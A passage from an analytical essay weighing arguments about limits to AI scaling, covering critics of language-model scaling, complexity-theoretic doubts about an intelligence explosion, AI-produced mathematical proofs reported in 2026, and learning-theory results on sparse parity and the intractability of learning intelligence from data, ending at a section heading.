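The robot shows that the method can work, but it doesn't show that language models can't acquire the same abilities. A model that predicts text well may need some representation of the events the text describes. Transformer says the leading language models are getting better at planning, though they are often unreliable on long tasks. World models can also use a great deal of compute. Google DeepMind announced in early 2025 that it would build "massive" models that simulate the world. Someone could therefore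 agree with LeCun about what is missing and still expect scaling to supply much of it.

#### Handling the unfamiliar

In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet makes the broader claim that a trained network is a curve fitted to its data, which works near the data and fails far from them. To learn the launch settings for a moon rocket, a network would need tens of thousands or even millions of trial launches, whereas engineers work out the physics and succeed after one or a few. In his view, current models can reuse and blend the small programs they memorised in training, but they cannot construct a new one when a situation requires it.

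Chollet supports this with examples of models failing at simple tasks. For a few months after its release, ChatGPT answered that 10 kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same, apparently because it had memorised the familiar trick question in which the weights are equal. He also says that leading models add numbers with only about 70 percent accuracy unless they can run code. He says models have grown by four or five orders of magnitude since he began describing such problems in 2017, without any progress on them.

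Later results have weakened that last claim. By Chollet's own account, models soon stopped making the mistake about the feathers, and they have since solved most of the puzzles in the first test he designed to measure adaptation to new problems. He attributes the disappearance of such mistakes to patching by the more than 25,000 people whom companies employ to review failures and write better answers. Patching could easily explain a correct answer to one famous riddle, but it is a much weaker explanation for success on problems written after the model's training. Larger pretraining runs do not fully explain the later successes either, because developers also added reinforcement learning and reasoning compute.

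### Doubts about the next increase in scale

#### From scaling back to research

Even if scaling has worked so far, the next increase may bring less. Sutskever divides recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and says that the field has now returned to research with much bigger computers. Companies liked scaling pretraining as a low-risk investment, since more data and compute reliably gave a better model. But the supply of text is finite, and Sutskever does not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

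Companies have since moved much of their compute into reinforcement learning, which Sutskever considers wasteful in its simple form. A model may take hundreds of thousands of steps on a problem before it receives a grade, and the training program then uses that one grade to adjust all of them. He expects researchers to make more use of value functions, which estimate partway through how well an attempt is going. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows that something went wrong before the game ends. Sutskever adds that anything a value function makes possible can also be done without one, only more slowly. This part of his case is therefore about efficiency, and enough compute could in principle make up for the missing algorithm.

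The Decoder (2025) reports Sutskever's later clarification that scaling will keep bringing improvements but that "something important" will still be missing, so his phrase "age of research" is not a prediction that progress will stop. He had told Patel that he had opinions about what makes people learn so well, but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them in detail. He had earlier told Reuters that "scaling the right thing" mattered more than ever. AI as Normal Technology's *Is AI progress slowing down?* quotes that comment but argues that declaring the end of model scaling is premature. It also treats industry leaders' changing opinions as a reason not to trust their forecasts.

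Sutskever also argues that finding a better algorithm does not require the largest computers. He and his colleagues trained AlexNet, their 2012 image-recognition network, on two graphics chips. No experiment in the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64 chips from 2017, which he equates to about two of today's. Patel objected that the transformer became the standard only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales. A laboratory with 50 promising ideas might need a lot of compute to find out which one keeps working at larger scales. Both points are plausible, and together they suggest that compute limits how quickly researchers can recognise a good algorithm more than whether they can think of one.

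#### Small models that beat large ones

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) asked whether bigger is always better, because governments were starting to regulate models by the compute used to train them. In a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, summarises two of her examples. Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent of the parameters. Hooker found a systematic trend of smaller models outperforming larger ones in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard.

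These examples refute the idea that parameter count determines a model's ability. They provide less evidence about compute, which also depends on the amount of training data. The newsletter AI Snake Oil observed that developers were making models smaller but training them for longer. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, an 8-billion-parameter model uses as much training compute as a 180-billion-parameter one if it is trained on 22.5 times as many tokens.

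The comparisons also involve newer small models and older large ones. They show that methods or data improved in the meantime, which supports Hooker's view that researchers can make progress in ways other than increasing model size. To show that returns to compute are falling, researchers would have to train small and large models with the same up-to-date method and find that the large model's advantage had shrunk.

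#### Observations and laws of nature

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, argues that scaling laws, unlike laws of nature, are observations that may stop holding. A curve that fits past training runs well may not fit future ones. For example, a straight line fits the height of a child who is 110 centimetres tall at five and grows six centimetres a year until ten, but it predicts a height of 3.2 metres at 40.

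Marcus has suggested that the trend might end because developers run out of suitable data or compute. He cited a manuscript, of which he later became a co-author, that estimated that scaling up enough to master BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, would take over a quarter of the electricity the United States used in 2022. He also suggested that some abilities might not improve with size. His example was understanding what speakers imply, such as when someone asks whether there is any milk and is told that the shop is still open.

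He is right that extrapolation needs more justification the further it goes beyond past data, but the same caution applies to predictions of failure. A task on which larger models have not yet improved may become easy at a greater size or with different training, and estimates of electricity use depend on the chips and methods of their time. An observed regularity can also be a good guide even if it is not a law of nature. Transformer is sympathetic to the search for alternatives but finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working.

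A scaling law could also hold exactly without settling the dispute. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) separate the claim that error falls as a power of compute from the claim that new abilities emerge as error falls. They consider the second claim unfalsifiable because it does not specify which abilities will appear or when, whereas experiments can refute the first. Marcus could therefore accept the scaling law and still doubt that it leads to general intelligence.

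### How much the critics agree

The few people whom commentators often list as former supporters of scaling hold quite different positions. LeCun rejects language models as the route to human-level AI. Sutskever expects present methods to keep improving but still fall short. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has given roughly even odds that scaling existing methods will be enough, and wants to pursue both scaling and new ideas.

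OpenAI's Sam Altman is even further from LeCun's position. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, quotes him in 2026 as betting that researchers can find a new architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on LSTMs, an earlier kind of network that processes text one step at a time. Marcus reads this as an admission that scaling will not be enough. In the quoted passage, Altman claims only that a better architecture probably exists and is worth looking for with AI's help. Someone could believe that and still expect present methods to reach general intelligence at greater expense. If today's models did help to find the new architecture, scaling would have contributed to the discovery.

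Most of these people have money at stake. LeCun and Sutskever have raised billions of dollars between them for alternatives, while Altman's company depends on investors continuing to fund data centres. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) recommend scepticism towards people assessing a technology in which they have a political or financial stake, which makes the opinions of ordinary researchers more interesting.

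The usual source for those opinions is the survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 percent doubted that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce artificial general intelligence. About 67 percent of participants worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research, 53 percent were in North America, and about a fifth were students (AAAI, 2025). Participants chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55 percent answered those on reasoning and 31 percent those on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76 percent figure probably comes from a self-selected subset of participants.

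The question covers every current approach, so it is broader than one about language models. It also doesn't specify how much a method can change and still count as current. AAAI prepared the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning was just becoming common. By November 2025, Sutskever believed, from what people were saying online, that companies were using more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. A respondent who had doubted that bigger pretraining runs would be enough might regard this as the new approach they thought was needed, or as further scaling of a current one. O'Donovan and colleagues analysed many more responses (4,260), but they collected them in mid-2024 and asked mainly about risks and benefits, so their survey does not show whether opinion on scaling has changed.

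### What would count against this position

The argument from learning efficiency would be much weaker if a scaled-up version of a current model could learn new games, tools and jobs from about as much experience as a person needs. The tasks would have to be ones that appeared after the model was trained, and preferably unlike anything its developers had practised it on. The strongest evidence against the argument about missing abilities would be a language model that, without a new learning algorithm, worked at an unfamiliar job for months and improved as a good employee does. Doubts about the next increase in scale would be much weaker if another hundredfold increase in compute, with the method held fixed, brought gains as broad as earlier increases did.

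Such tests are hard to run cleanly because developers constantly change their methods. If general intelligence arrived after a dozen modest improvements, critics could call any of them the missing algorithm, just as Amodei's defenders could blame a failure on the data or the objective. Critics can avoid this by saying in advance which changes would count as a new method. LeCun nearly does this, because a language model that reached human-level intelligence mainly through greater scale would prove him wrong. Even that result would not refute Altman's bet, because someone might still find a better architecture.

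## The case that hard problems limit what compute can buy

Some problems may not have the better algorithms that critics of scaling hope somebody will find. Since the 1970s, various writers have argued that this is true of many of the tasks people want intelligence for. If so, a machine with a million times more compute might be only a little more capable.

### From the combinatorial explosion to chemistry

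In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill gave a discouraging assessment of AI research and blamed a "combinatorial explosion". A program that proves theorems by combining known facts has more combinations to try as it accumulates facts. If it has ten options at each step, there are 10^10 possible ten-step proofs and 10^20 possible twenty-step proofs. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, quote his verdict that this explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power".

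A year later the computer scientist Michael Rabin gave the worry a mathematical basis. He and a colleague had studied statements about whole numbers that involve addition but not multiplication. Algorithms can decide whether any such statement is true, but the two proved that every such algorithm needs more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps for some statements of length n, where c is a positive constant and n is large enough. If c were 1/10, that would be about four billion steps for a statement of 50 symbols and more than 10^308 for one of 100. Rabin suggested that theorem-proving programs might perform badly for reasons that no programmer could fix.

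Naam's *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* (2014) applied similar reasoning to intelligence itself. He was arguing against a "hard takeoff", in which each AI quickly designs a smarter one. He wrote that most interesting problems get disproportionately harder as they grow. His main example was chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, but nobody solves the underlying equations exactly for more than a few electrons. Even the fastest approximations take about N² steps for a system of size N. With a trillion times more compute, such a method could handle systems a million times larger. One standard accurate method takes N⁷ steps, so the same increase would let it handle systems only about 50 times larger.

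Theorists have proved that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, argued that people who work on such problems therefore need not fear running out of work. He saw intelligence as a huge collection of tasks of very different complexity, and expected many of them to remain beyond automation.

### Naam's arithmetic

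Naam believes that people can build minds in software, and his argument is about how far those minds could then improve themselves. It begins with a team that builds an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team, where intelligence means ability to do AI research. The team is at level 1 and the AI is at level 2. If the effort of designing a mind grows with the square of its level, the AI, which can put in twice the team's effort, can reach a level √2, or about 1.41, times the level the team reached. Its successor is at level 2.83, a gain of about 40 percent. The next is at 3.36, a gain of 19 percent, and the levels approach 4 without reaching it.

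In the original version, Naam wrote that the AI could design a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself. That would follow if a mind at level 2 could design one only at level √2, but under that rule a team at level 1 could not have built the AI. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, also objected that an AI could match itself by copying its own program. Naam's updated version gives the gains of 40 and 19 percent instead.

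The corrected result still depends heavily on the exponent. If effort grows as the k-th power of the level, the levels approach 2^(k/(k−1)):

| Power k | Level approached | Multiple of the first AI's level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No limit | No limit |
| 1.1 | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.83 | 1.41 |

Naam concludes that takeoff requires difficulty to grow linearly or very nearly so. But an exponent of 1.1 still allows a more than thousandfold improvement before progress stops. Nobody has measured the exponent for designing minds, and chemistry gives little indication of its value.

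The ceiling also exists only because every generation has the same time and computers. If the first AI had twice the resources of its human designers, and each successor had twice as much as the one before, the levels would be 2, 4, 8 and 16, even with an exponent of 2. Naam acknowledged in a follow-up that the calculation left out general improvements in hardware. His own example of self-improvement, the chipmaker Intel, did not level off either. Intel used its processors to design better ones, and the time chips took to double in power stayed roughly constant. This constant doubling time is evidence against a sudden takeoff, but it still means exponential growth.

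It is also unclear what a level of 4 would mean in practice. A system four times as good at AI research as the entire team behind the first AI might outperform every human research group.

Other forms of diminishing returns produce no ceiling. A post from CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, considers what would happen if intelligence grew at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. Over time T it would grow roughly as T log T, which is slightly faster than a straight line and has no limit. The post describes such diminishing returns as plausible for machine design but says "We can't know for sure". Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, likewise compared the question to the Drake equation for extraterrestrial life, which multiplies several probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

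### The argument in steps

Gwern, who also wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis*, turned these arguments into a series of premises. Slightly condensed, they are:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are in difficult classes, such as the NP-hard problems.
2. Any agent can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than other agents can.
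4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly larger reward.
5. Slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. If each AI makes little difference, all AIs together also make little difference.

The conclusion is that AI will not change the world much. Gwern accepts the logic but considers each of the first five premises questionable or false.

#### Whether the tasks are really hard

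A problem's complexity class usually describes the computation needed to solve every possible case exactly. A travelling salesman problem with 85,900 cities has more than 10^386,000 possible tours, but researchers have found the shortest tour for a problem of that size. By 2007 they had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474 percent longer than the shortest possible tour.

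Specialising can help too. A program that sorts n items by comparing them needs about n log n steps, but one that sorts whole numbers within a known range needs only about n. People can also sometimes change the problem. A warehouse robot does not need human-level vision if its owner puts barcodes on the floor. Naam cited protein folding as exponentially difficult in some important cases. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 has since learned from known proteins to predict the shapes of many others accurately, without simulating how they fold.

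*10 quick takes about AGI* makes the more general objection that a worst-case result does not prevent someone from finding a regularity in the one case they need to solve, or a way to avoid solving it.

#### What extra speed and compute can do

Complexity theory ignores constant factors, so two agents can face the same growth in required computation and still perform very differently. Gwern points out that careful programming and specialised chips can speed up a computation by several orders of magnitude. An agent can also acquire more computers, as large technology companies do.

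These replies work well when the compute a problem needs grows as a low power of its size, n. They are much weaker when it grows as 2^n, because a million times more compute then raises the largest solvable n by only about 20. The premise that the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems therefore holds for exponential tasks that offer no approximation or shortcut. It is not known how many important tasks are like that.

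Even those tasks may not matter when comparing people with machines. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, observes that if P and NP differ, this plausibly limits human brains as much as computers. To surpass people, a machine needs only imperfect methods that are better than those people inherited from evolution. This is a strong reply to Myhrvold, who took chess and Go as his examples of impressive AI. Go on boards of any size is at least as hard as the NP-hard problems, but programs play the ordinary game far better than any person.

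#### What a small advantage is worth

Gwern also uses chess to show that a small advantage can have large effects. In 2016, the gap between the top chess program's rating and Magnus Carlsen's peak rating implied that the program would score about 94 percent against him. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match 99.8 percent of the time. Small advantages can likewise accumulate for an investor or a company.

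The value of a small improvement depends on the task, and complexity theory does not measure this value. In a contest such as chess, a slightly better player can win the whole prize, while a forecaster who can predict the weather slightly further ahead gains only slightly more warning.

Millions of copies of one trained system with ordinary human abilities could also change an economy, even if none was better than a person at solving hard problems.

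### Complexity as a rule of thumb

Complexity classes offer some guidance about what an AI can do, though Gwern somewhat understates it in concluding that they offer little. Someone who knew only that sorting takes about n log n steps would correctly guess that computers can sort very long lists. Exact quantum simulation appears to take exponential time on ordinary computers, so the same person, told this, would correctly expect trouble with large molecules. Such guesses can be wrong, but they are useful until someone has studied the actual task. They are more reliable when based on the average difficulty of finding a good enough answer.

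Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, relies more heavily on complexity. He argues that nobody can prove theorems about intelligence because it has no technical definition, whereas hardness has one. In his view, natural hard problems will limit a superintelligence much as they limit people. His best example is cryptography, where an attacker without the key has to solve a hard problem to read a message.

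Ciphers, though, are built on problems chosen for their hardness, so they are weak evidence about how hard problems from nature or business are. Adams also mentions the travelling salesman problem, which existing software handles very well in practice. Even a sound cipher protects a message only against direct attempts to break it. Gwern notes that the US National Security Agency gets around encryption by stealing keys and tampering with hardware.

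Some of the beliefs behind hardness arguments may also be false. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is the widely held belief that satisfying a list of simple logical conditions on n variables takes at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above zero. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, the company released the output so that experts could start working out what it means.

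Even a correct disproof would not show that these problems have polynomial-time algorithms. Their running time might still grow as 2^√n, for example. If the largest problem we could solve had 2,500 variables, 1,000 times more compute would then raise that limit to about 3,600. This gain is modest, but much larger than the ten variables the same increase would add if running time grew as 2^n.

### Mathematics as a test

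Mathematics is a good place to test the hardness argument, because the theory is exact and a computer can check a finished proof. Dean and Naibo begin with the problem of deciding whether a statement follows from a set of axioms. For the axioms mathematicians normally use, no algorithm can do this for every statement. Even in much weaker systems, the computation required is often exponential or worse. They take these results as a measure of how hard it is to find proofs, and conclude that AI will not make finding them substantially easier.

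Computers had already settled some open questions in mathematics. One was whether the whole numbers from 1 upwards can each be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. In 2016 researchers found such a colouring up to 7,824 and proved that none exists up to 7,825. The second result involved 3,745 variables, which gave more than 10^1,127 combinations, and its proof took up over 200 terabytes. The program could rule out most combinations without trying them one by one.

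A later system, FunSearch, combined a language model with an evolutionary search that kept the most successful programs. It found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, as the problem defines a line. The previous record was 496. FunSearch needed about 2.5 million attempts, whereas a complete search would have covered more than 10^1,975 sets.

Dean and Naibo classify both results as brute force because the programs generated and tested possible answers, though not necessarily every one, without using much knowledge of the subject. Success also depended on finding a single finite object, such as a set of points or the number 7,825. Many famous questions have a different form. The Riemann hypothesis, for instance, concerns infinitely many points where a certain function equals zero, so no number of confirmed cases can prove it. Dean and Naibo therefore expect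 AI's influence on mathematics to be "evolutionary rather than revolutionary".

#### The results of 2026

Two years later, AI systems had produced apparent solutions to problems on Dean and Naibo's own list of famous open questions. The best known are among the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an AI-generated proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. OpenAI also published a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved but noted some controversy. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later found that the Lean code and the paper do not match. Hindustan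 Times reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a real solution.

In November, a committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI said it was satisfied with a proof of half of another prize problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* describes this half as the question of whether Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. The committee published about a million lines of Lean code. OpenAI had not released the 1,147-page written proof, and the committee members do not claim to understand it fully.

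On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He chose the approach, and Claude supplied key steps, some of which he does not yet fully understand. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that James Maynard of Oxford was 98 or 99 percent certain that the proof was correct. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says that specialists in computer-checked mathematics have certified it. But Lean, the proof-checking software, cannot confirm that the statement in the code is the Riemann hypothesis, and the first article says that nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming this.

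If these proofs hold, they do not contradict the theorems that Dean and Naibo cite, since still no algorithm can decide every statement. But they do undermine the premise that the difficulty of this general problem reflects the difficulty of the questions mathematicians actually ask. Dean and Naibo noted that those questions might be easier than arbitrary ones, and that an AI solution to a famous problem would be highly relevant to their argument.

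They could reply that a proof is a finite object, so finding one is still a search. That is true, but no computer could find a long proof by blindly trying combinations of symbols. The systems must have tried only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, and complexity theory sets no general limit on how much computation that kind of selection can save.

Companies rarely announce failed attempts, so AI's failure rate can't be inferred from its famous successes. Tests with a fixed list of problems are more informative. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, scored 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult problems with known answers. But in a fixed-budget run by Epoch AI, AI solved only 2 of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI has also published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, but without independent verification they are little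 evidence of its success rate.

Earlier human work may have made some of the successes possible. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, told Mint that he knows of no similar starting point for the other half of the problem, the mass gap, and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

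### Measured diminishing returns

Naam returned to self-improvement in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), where he uses data about AI research to estimate that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be wrong too.

One of his figures comes from OpenAI, where tokens used per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If experiments grew as a power of tokens, the exponent would be about 0.1. At that rate, doubling the number of experiments would take about 1,000 times as many tokens. But the figures do not measure how useful the experiments were, and a shortage of chips to run them on could also have kept the number down.

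In his essay on agents working in parallel, Naam contrasts such evidence with the assumptions behind forecasts of an intelligence explosion. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's illustrative model assumes that twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. Naam thinks the clearest evidence from larger teams of agents points to logarithmic returns or worse. With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in agents brings the same gain. He considers this too little to sustain an explosion if each further improvement requires proportionally more research.

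About 10,000 agents worked simultaneously for 88 hours on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, equivalent to about 100 years of continuous work by one agent. The proof is limited evidence against him, because we can't tell from one run whether 1,000 agents would also have succeeded, or whether 100,000 could have solved something harder. To find out, researchers would need to give teams of different sizes the same set of difficult problems.

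*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds a constraint based on time rather than difficulty. Growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if the time each generation needs to produce the next shrinks rapidly towards zero. Growth that doesn't meet this condition can still be faster than exponential, so ruling out the most extreme kind of explosion does not rule out very rapid progress.

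The economics writer Noah Smith, who published both of Naam's essays, is undecided about them because the case rests on many assumptions. He also doubts that the question matters much in practice. He argues that AI is improving so quickly that it will probably far exceed human ability in most or all areas before long, with or without an intelligence explosion.

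## Whether learning intelligence from data is intractable

Lighthill, Naam and others worried about the problems an intelligent machine would face after it was built. Training the machine could be even harder. A program with human abilities might exist, fit on an ordinary computer and answer within seconds, yet finding it from examples of what people do might take more computation than is feasible.

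In 2024 a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists published what they described as a proof that learning intelligence from data is intractable. Their argument belongs to computational learning theory, which studies how much data and computation a learner needs. Researchers in this field have been proving since the 1980s that some things are intractable to learn, but they dispute whether human intelligence is one of them.

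### Enough data and enough compute

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a definition of learning from examples, now called PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct". An unknown rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to every input, as a spam filter does to emails. A learning algorithm is given only the class of rules that this one belongs to and some inputs drawn at random from a distribution, each with its correct label. It has to produce its own rule that predicts the labels of new inputs from the same distribution.

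A class of rules is efficiently PAC learnable if a single algorithm can reach an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for every rule in the class, every distribution of inputs, and any ε and δ above zero. The algorithm's running time must grow at most polynomially with the input size, the rule size, 1/ε and 1/δ. Hirahara and Nanashima, in *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica*, point out that this standard is worst-case over both rules and input distributions. A class can fail it because of a few strange rules that would never arise in practice.

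In this model, data is often the smaller obstacle. Suppose that a learner has N candidate rules and picks any one that agrees with all m of its examples. A rule with an error rate above ε agrees with them all by luck with a probability below (1 − ε)^m. The chance that any bad rule survives is therefore below N(1 − ε)^m, which is less than δ once

m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Now suppose the candidates are all programs of 1,000 bits and one of them is perfect. If ε and δ are both 1 percent, about 70,000 examples are enough, and doubling the length of the programs roughly doubles that number. The examples contain enough information to identify a good program, but finding it is difficult. There are about 10^301 programs of 1,000 bits, so a learner that tested them one by one would never finish.

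### Functions that are hard to learn

A famous early result concerns a neural network with only three nodes. Two nodes each add up weighted inputs and output 1 if the total passes a threshold, and the third combines their outputs in the same way. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network Is NP-Complete* (1988), Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether any choice of weights makes this network fit a given set of examples.

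The theorem about three-node networks concerns a network of fixed design that has to fit the worst possible examples perfectly, so it doesn't show that training billions of parameters is intractable. Blum and Rivest described a case in which training becomes easier when the learner switches to a more powerful representation. Hirahara's *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* cites a similar result by Leonard Pitt and Valiant about rules that list a few alternatives, such as "fever and cough, or rash and recent travel". Learning such rules is NP-hard if the learner has to answer with a rule of the same form, but it can be done in polynomial time if the learner may use a more expressive form, as long as the number of alternatives is fixed. Developers use the same freedom when they train a network much larger than the smallest one that could do the job.

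Michael Kearns and Valiant showed in 1989 that this freedom does not always help. With a public-key cipher, anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. An attacker can therefore encrypt a million messages and train on them, using the encrypted text as the input and one bit of the original as the label. A short, fast program can predict the labels, since the key holder uses one to decrypt messages. But a method that learned to predict them even slightly better than guessing would break the cipher.

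Kearns and Valiant showed that if common ciphers are secure, no efficient method can learn certain functions that a simple neural network with a few layers can compute, whatever form the method's answer takes. Such a network would be easy to run but infeasible to copy from its inputs and outputs. *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate* notes that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some classes of functions are hard to learn even when all inputs are equally likely, so the difficulty does not always come from contrived inputs.

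These functions come from ciphers, so they are a poor guide to how hard it is to learn language or chess. But they do rule out a learning method that works on everything.

### Parity, and what intermediate steps can do

Some hard learning problems, such as sparse parity, do not look like ciphers. In one version, each input is a string of 50 bits, and its label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in positions 3, 8 and 21 are 1. The other 47 bits are irrelevant. Anyone who knows the three positions can work out a label at once, but a learner has to find them among the 19,600 ways to choose 3 positions from 50. With 10 relevant positions, there are about 10 billion ways.

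Parity is hard to learn because it offers no partial clues. If the inputs are random and the label depends on three bits, including bits 3 and 8, then bit 3 is 1 just as often when the label is 1 as when it is 0. No combination of bits 3 and 8 predicts the label either, so a learner needs all three bits together. Neural network training relies on partial clues, since each small correction follows a slight improvement measured on the data. *The subset parity learning problem*, an essay published on the AI Alignment Forum, compares the signal to a box that displays "warmer" or "colder" to someone hunting for a hidden object, when the word is nearly always random.

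The essay also describes a guessing game in which one player secretly chooses the subset of bits and the other chooses a learning method. For methods that learn from slightly noisy corrections, the chance of reaching even 51 percent accuracy shrinks exponentially as the number of bits grows. *The subset parity learning problem* explains that this result follows from how little information each correction provides, and that it doesn't depend on whether P equals NP.

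When only k of the n bits matter, the compute required by such methods grows roughly as n^k. With 50 bits, each additional relevant bit multiplies the required compute by up to about 50, so a thousand times more compute is enough for fewer than two additional relevant bits.

Boaz Barak and colleagues tested this on real networks in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022). Networks of several designs learned sparse parities in close to the theoretical minimum number of steps for methods of this kind. Their accuracy stayed near 50 percent for most of the training and then rose abruptly. Barak and colleagues showed that the networks had not found the answer by luck, because training had been strengthening the connections to the relevant bits all along, by amounts too small to affect the loss. A flat loss curve is therefore weak evidence that a network is learning nothing. But the experiments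 give no reason to think that bigger networks avoid the growth in computation.

A better algorithm for parity has been known for centuries. Each example is a linear equation about which positions count, in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Given slightly more than 50 examples, the elimination method taught in school for simultaneous equations will usually find the positions in roughly 50³ (125,000) steps, whether there are 3 of them or 25. Gradient-based training corresponds to insertion sort in the critics' example. But elimination works only if you already know that the labels are parities, and it fails if some of the labels are wrong. Nobody knows an efficient method for the version with errors.

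Changing the data can help as much as changing the algorithm. Suppose each example also includes the running parity of the relevant bits, starting with the first two and adding one bit at a time. Each entry depends on only two earlier values, so the learner can find one pair at a time. The table compares how many candidates a simple search would have to consider for 50-bit inputs.

| Relevant bits | Sets of positions, with final labels only | Pairs, with every intermediate result |
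|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19,600 | 2,500 |
| 5 | about 2.1 million | 5,204 |
| 10 | about 10 billion | 12,909 |
| 20 | about 47 trillion | 32,794 |

Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua proved in 2022 that training on intermediate results makes parity learnable for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved a similar result for a simple transformer in 2024. If the training data contain the correct intermediate parities and the model sees the correct earlier ones as it learns each new step, a single update to its parameters is enough to learn parity. Without intermediate results, gradient-based training needs very many updates.

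Language models can benefit from intermediate steps because people write many of them down in textbooks, proofs and computer code. A model trained on such text may learn things that it could never have learned from final answers alone. This only helps when someone has recorded useful steps, and the doctors whose rules AI researchers collected in the 1970s could not put all of theirs into words. But most natural tasks are also easier to learn than parity, because partial knowledge helps. For example, a model that recognizes only that a passage is about cooking can predict the next word better than one that doesn't.

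### The Ingenia Theorem

Unlike these results, a theorem by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five co-authors is about human intelligence. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue that the human mind may well be a form of computation, so a machine with human abilities is possible in principle, but they say they "formally prove" that creating one is intractable.

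They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build such a machine from data about human behaviour. They make her task easier than any real engineer's. Her data contain no errors or bias. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and some program that meets her target is guaranteed to exist. They argue that if the task is intractable even for her, it must be at least as hard for a real company.

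#### The problem she has to solve

The formal version of her task is a problem that van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning. A situation s is a string of n bits, and a behaviour is a string of some fixed number of bits. Out of the set B of all behaviours, a smaller set B_s contains those that a person might display in situation s. Dr. Ingenia can draw as many pairs of situations and human behaviours as she likes from a distribution D. She also has a limit K on the size of the program she can store. She has to find a program A, no larger than K, such that for a random situation s

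Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + margin

The fraction on the right is the score a program would get by choosing behaviours at random. The margin above this score can be tiny, as long as it does not shrink faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. She also doesn't have to succeed every time, since her chance of success only has to meet the same condition.

Suppose there are 256 possible behaviours, 16 of them are humanly possible in each situation, and each situation is n = 100 bits long. Random guessing picks a humanly possible behaviour 6.25 percent of the time. If a program must beat guessing by a margin of 1/n², it needs to score 6.26 percent. If the required chance of finding such a program is 1/n, the search needs to succeed in only one attempt out of a hundred. Van Rooij and colleagues chose this standard for human-like behaviour because it is extremely low.

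#### The reduction

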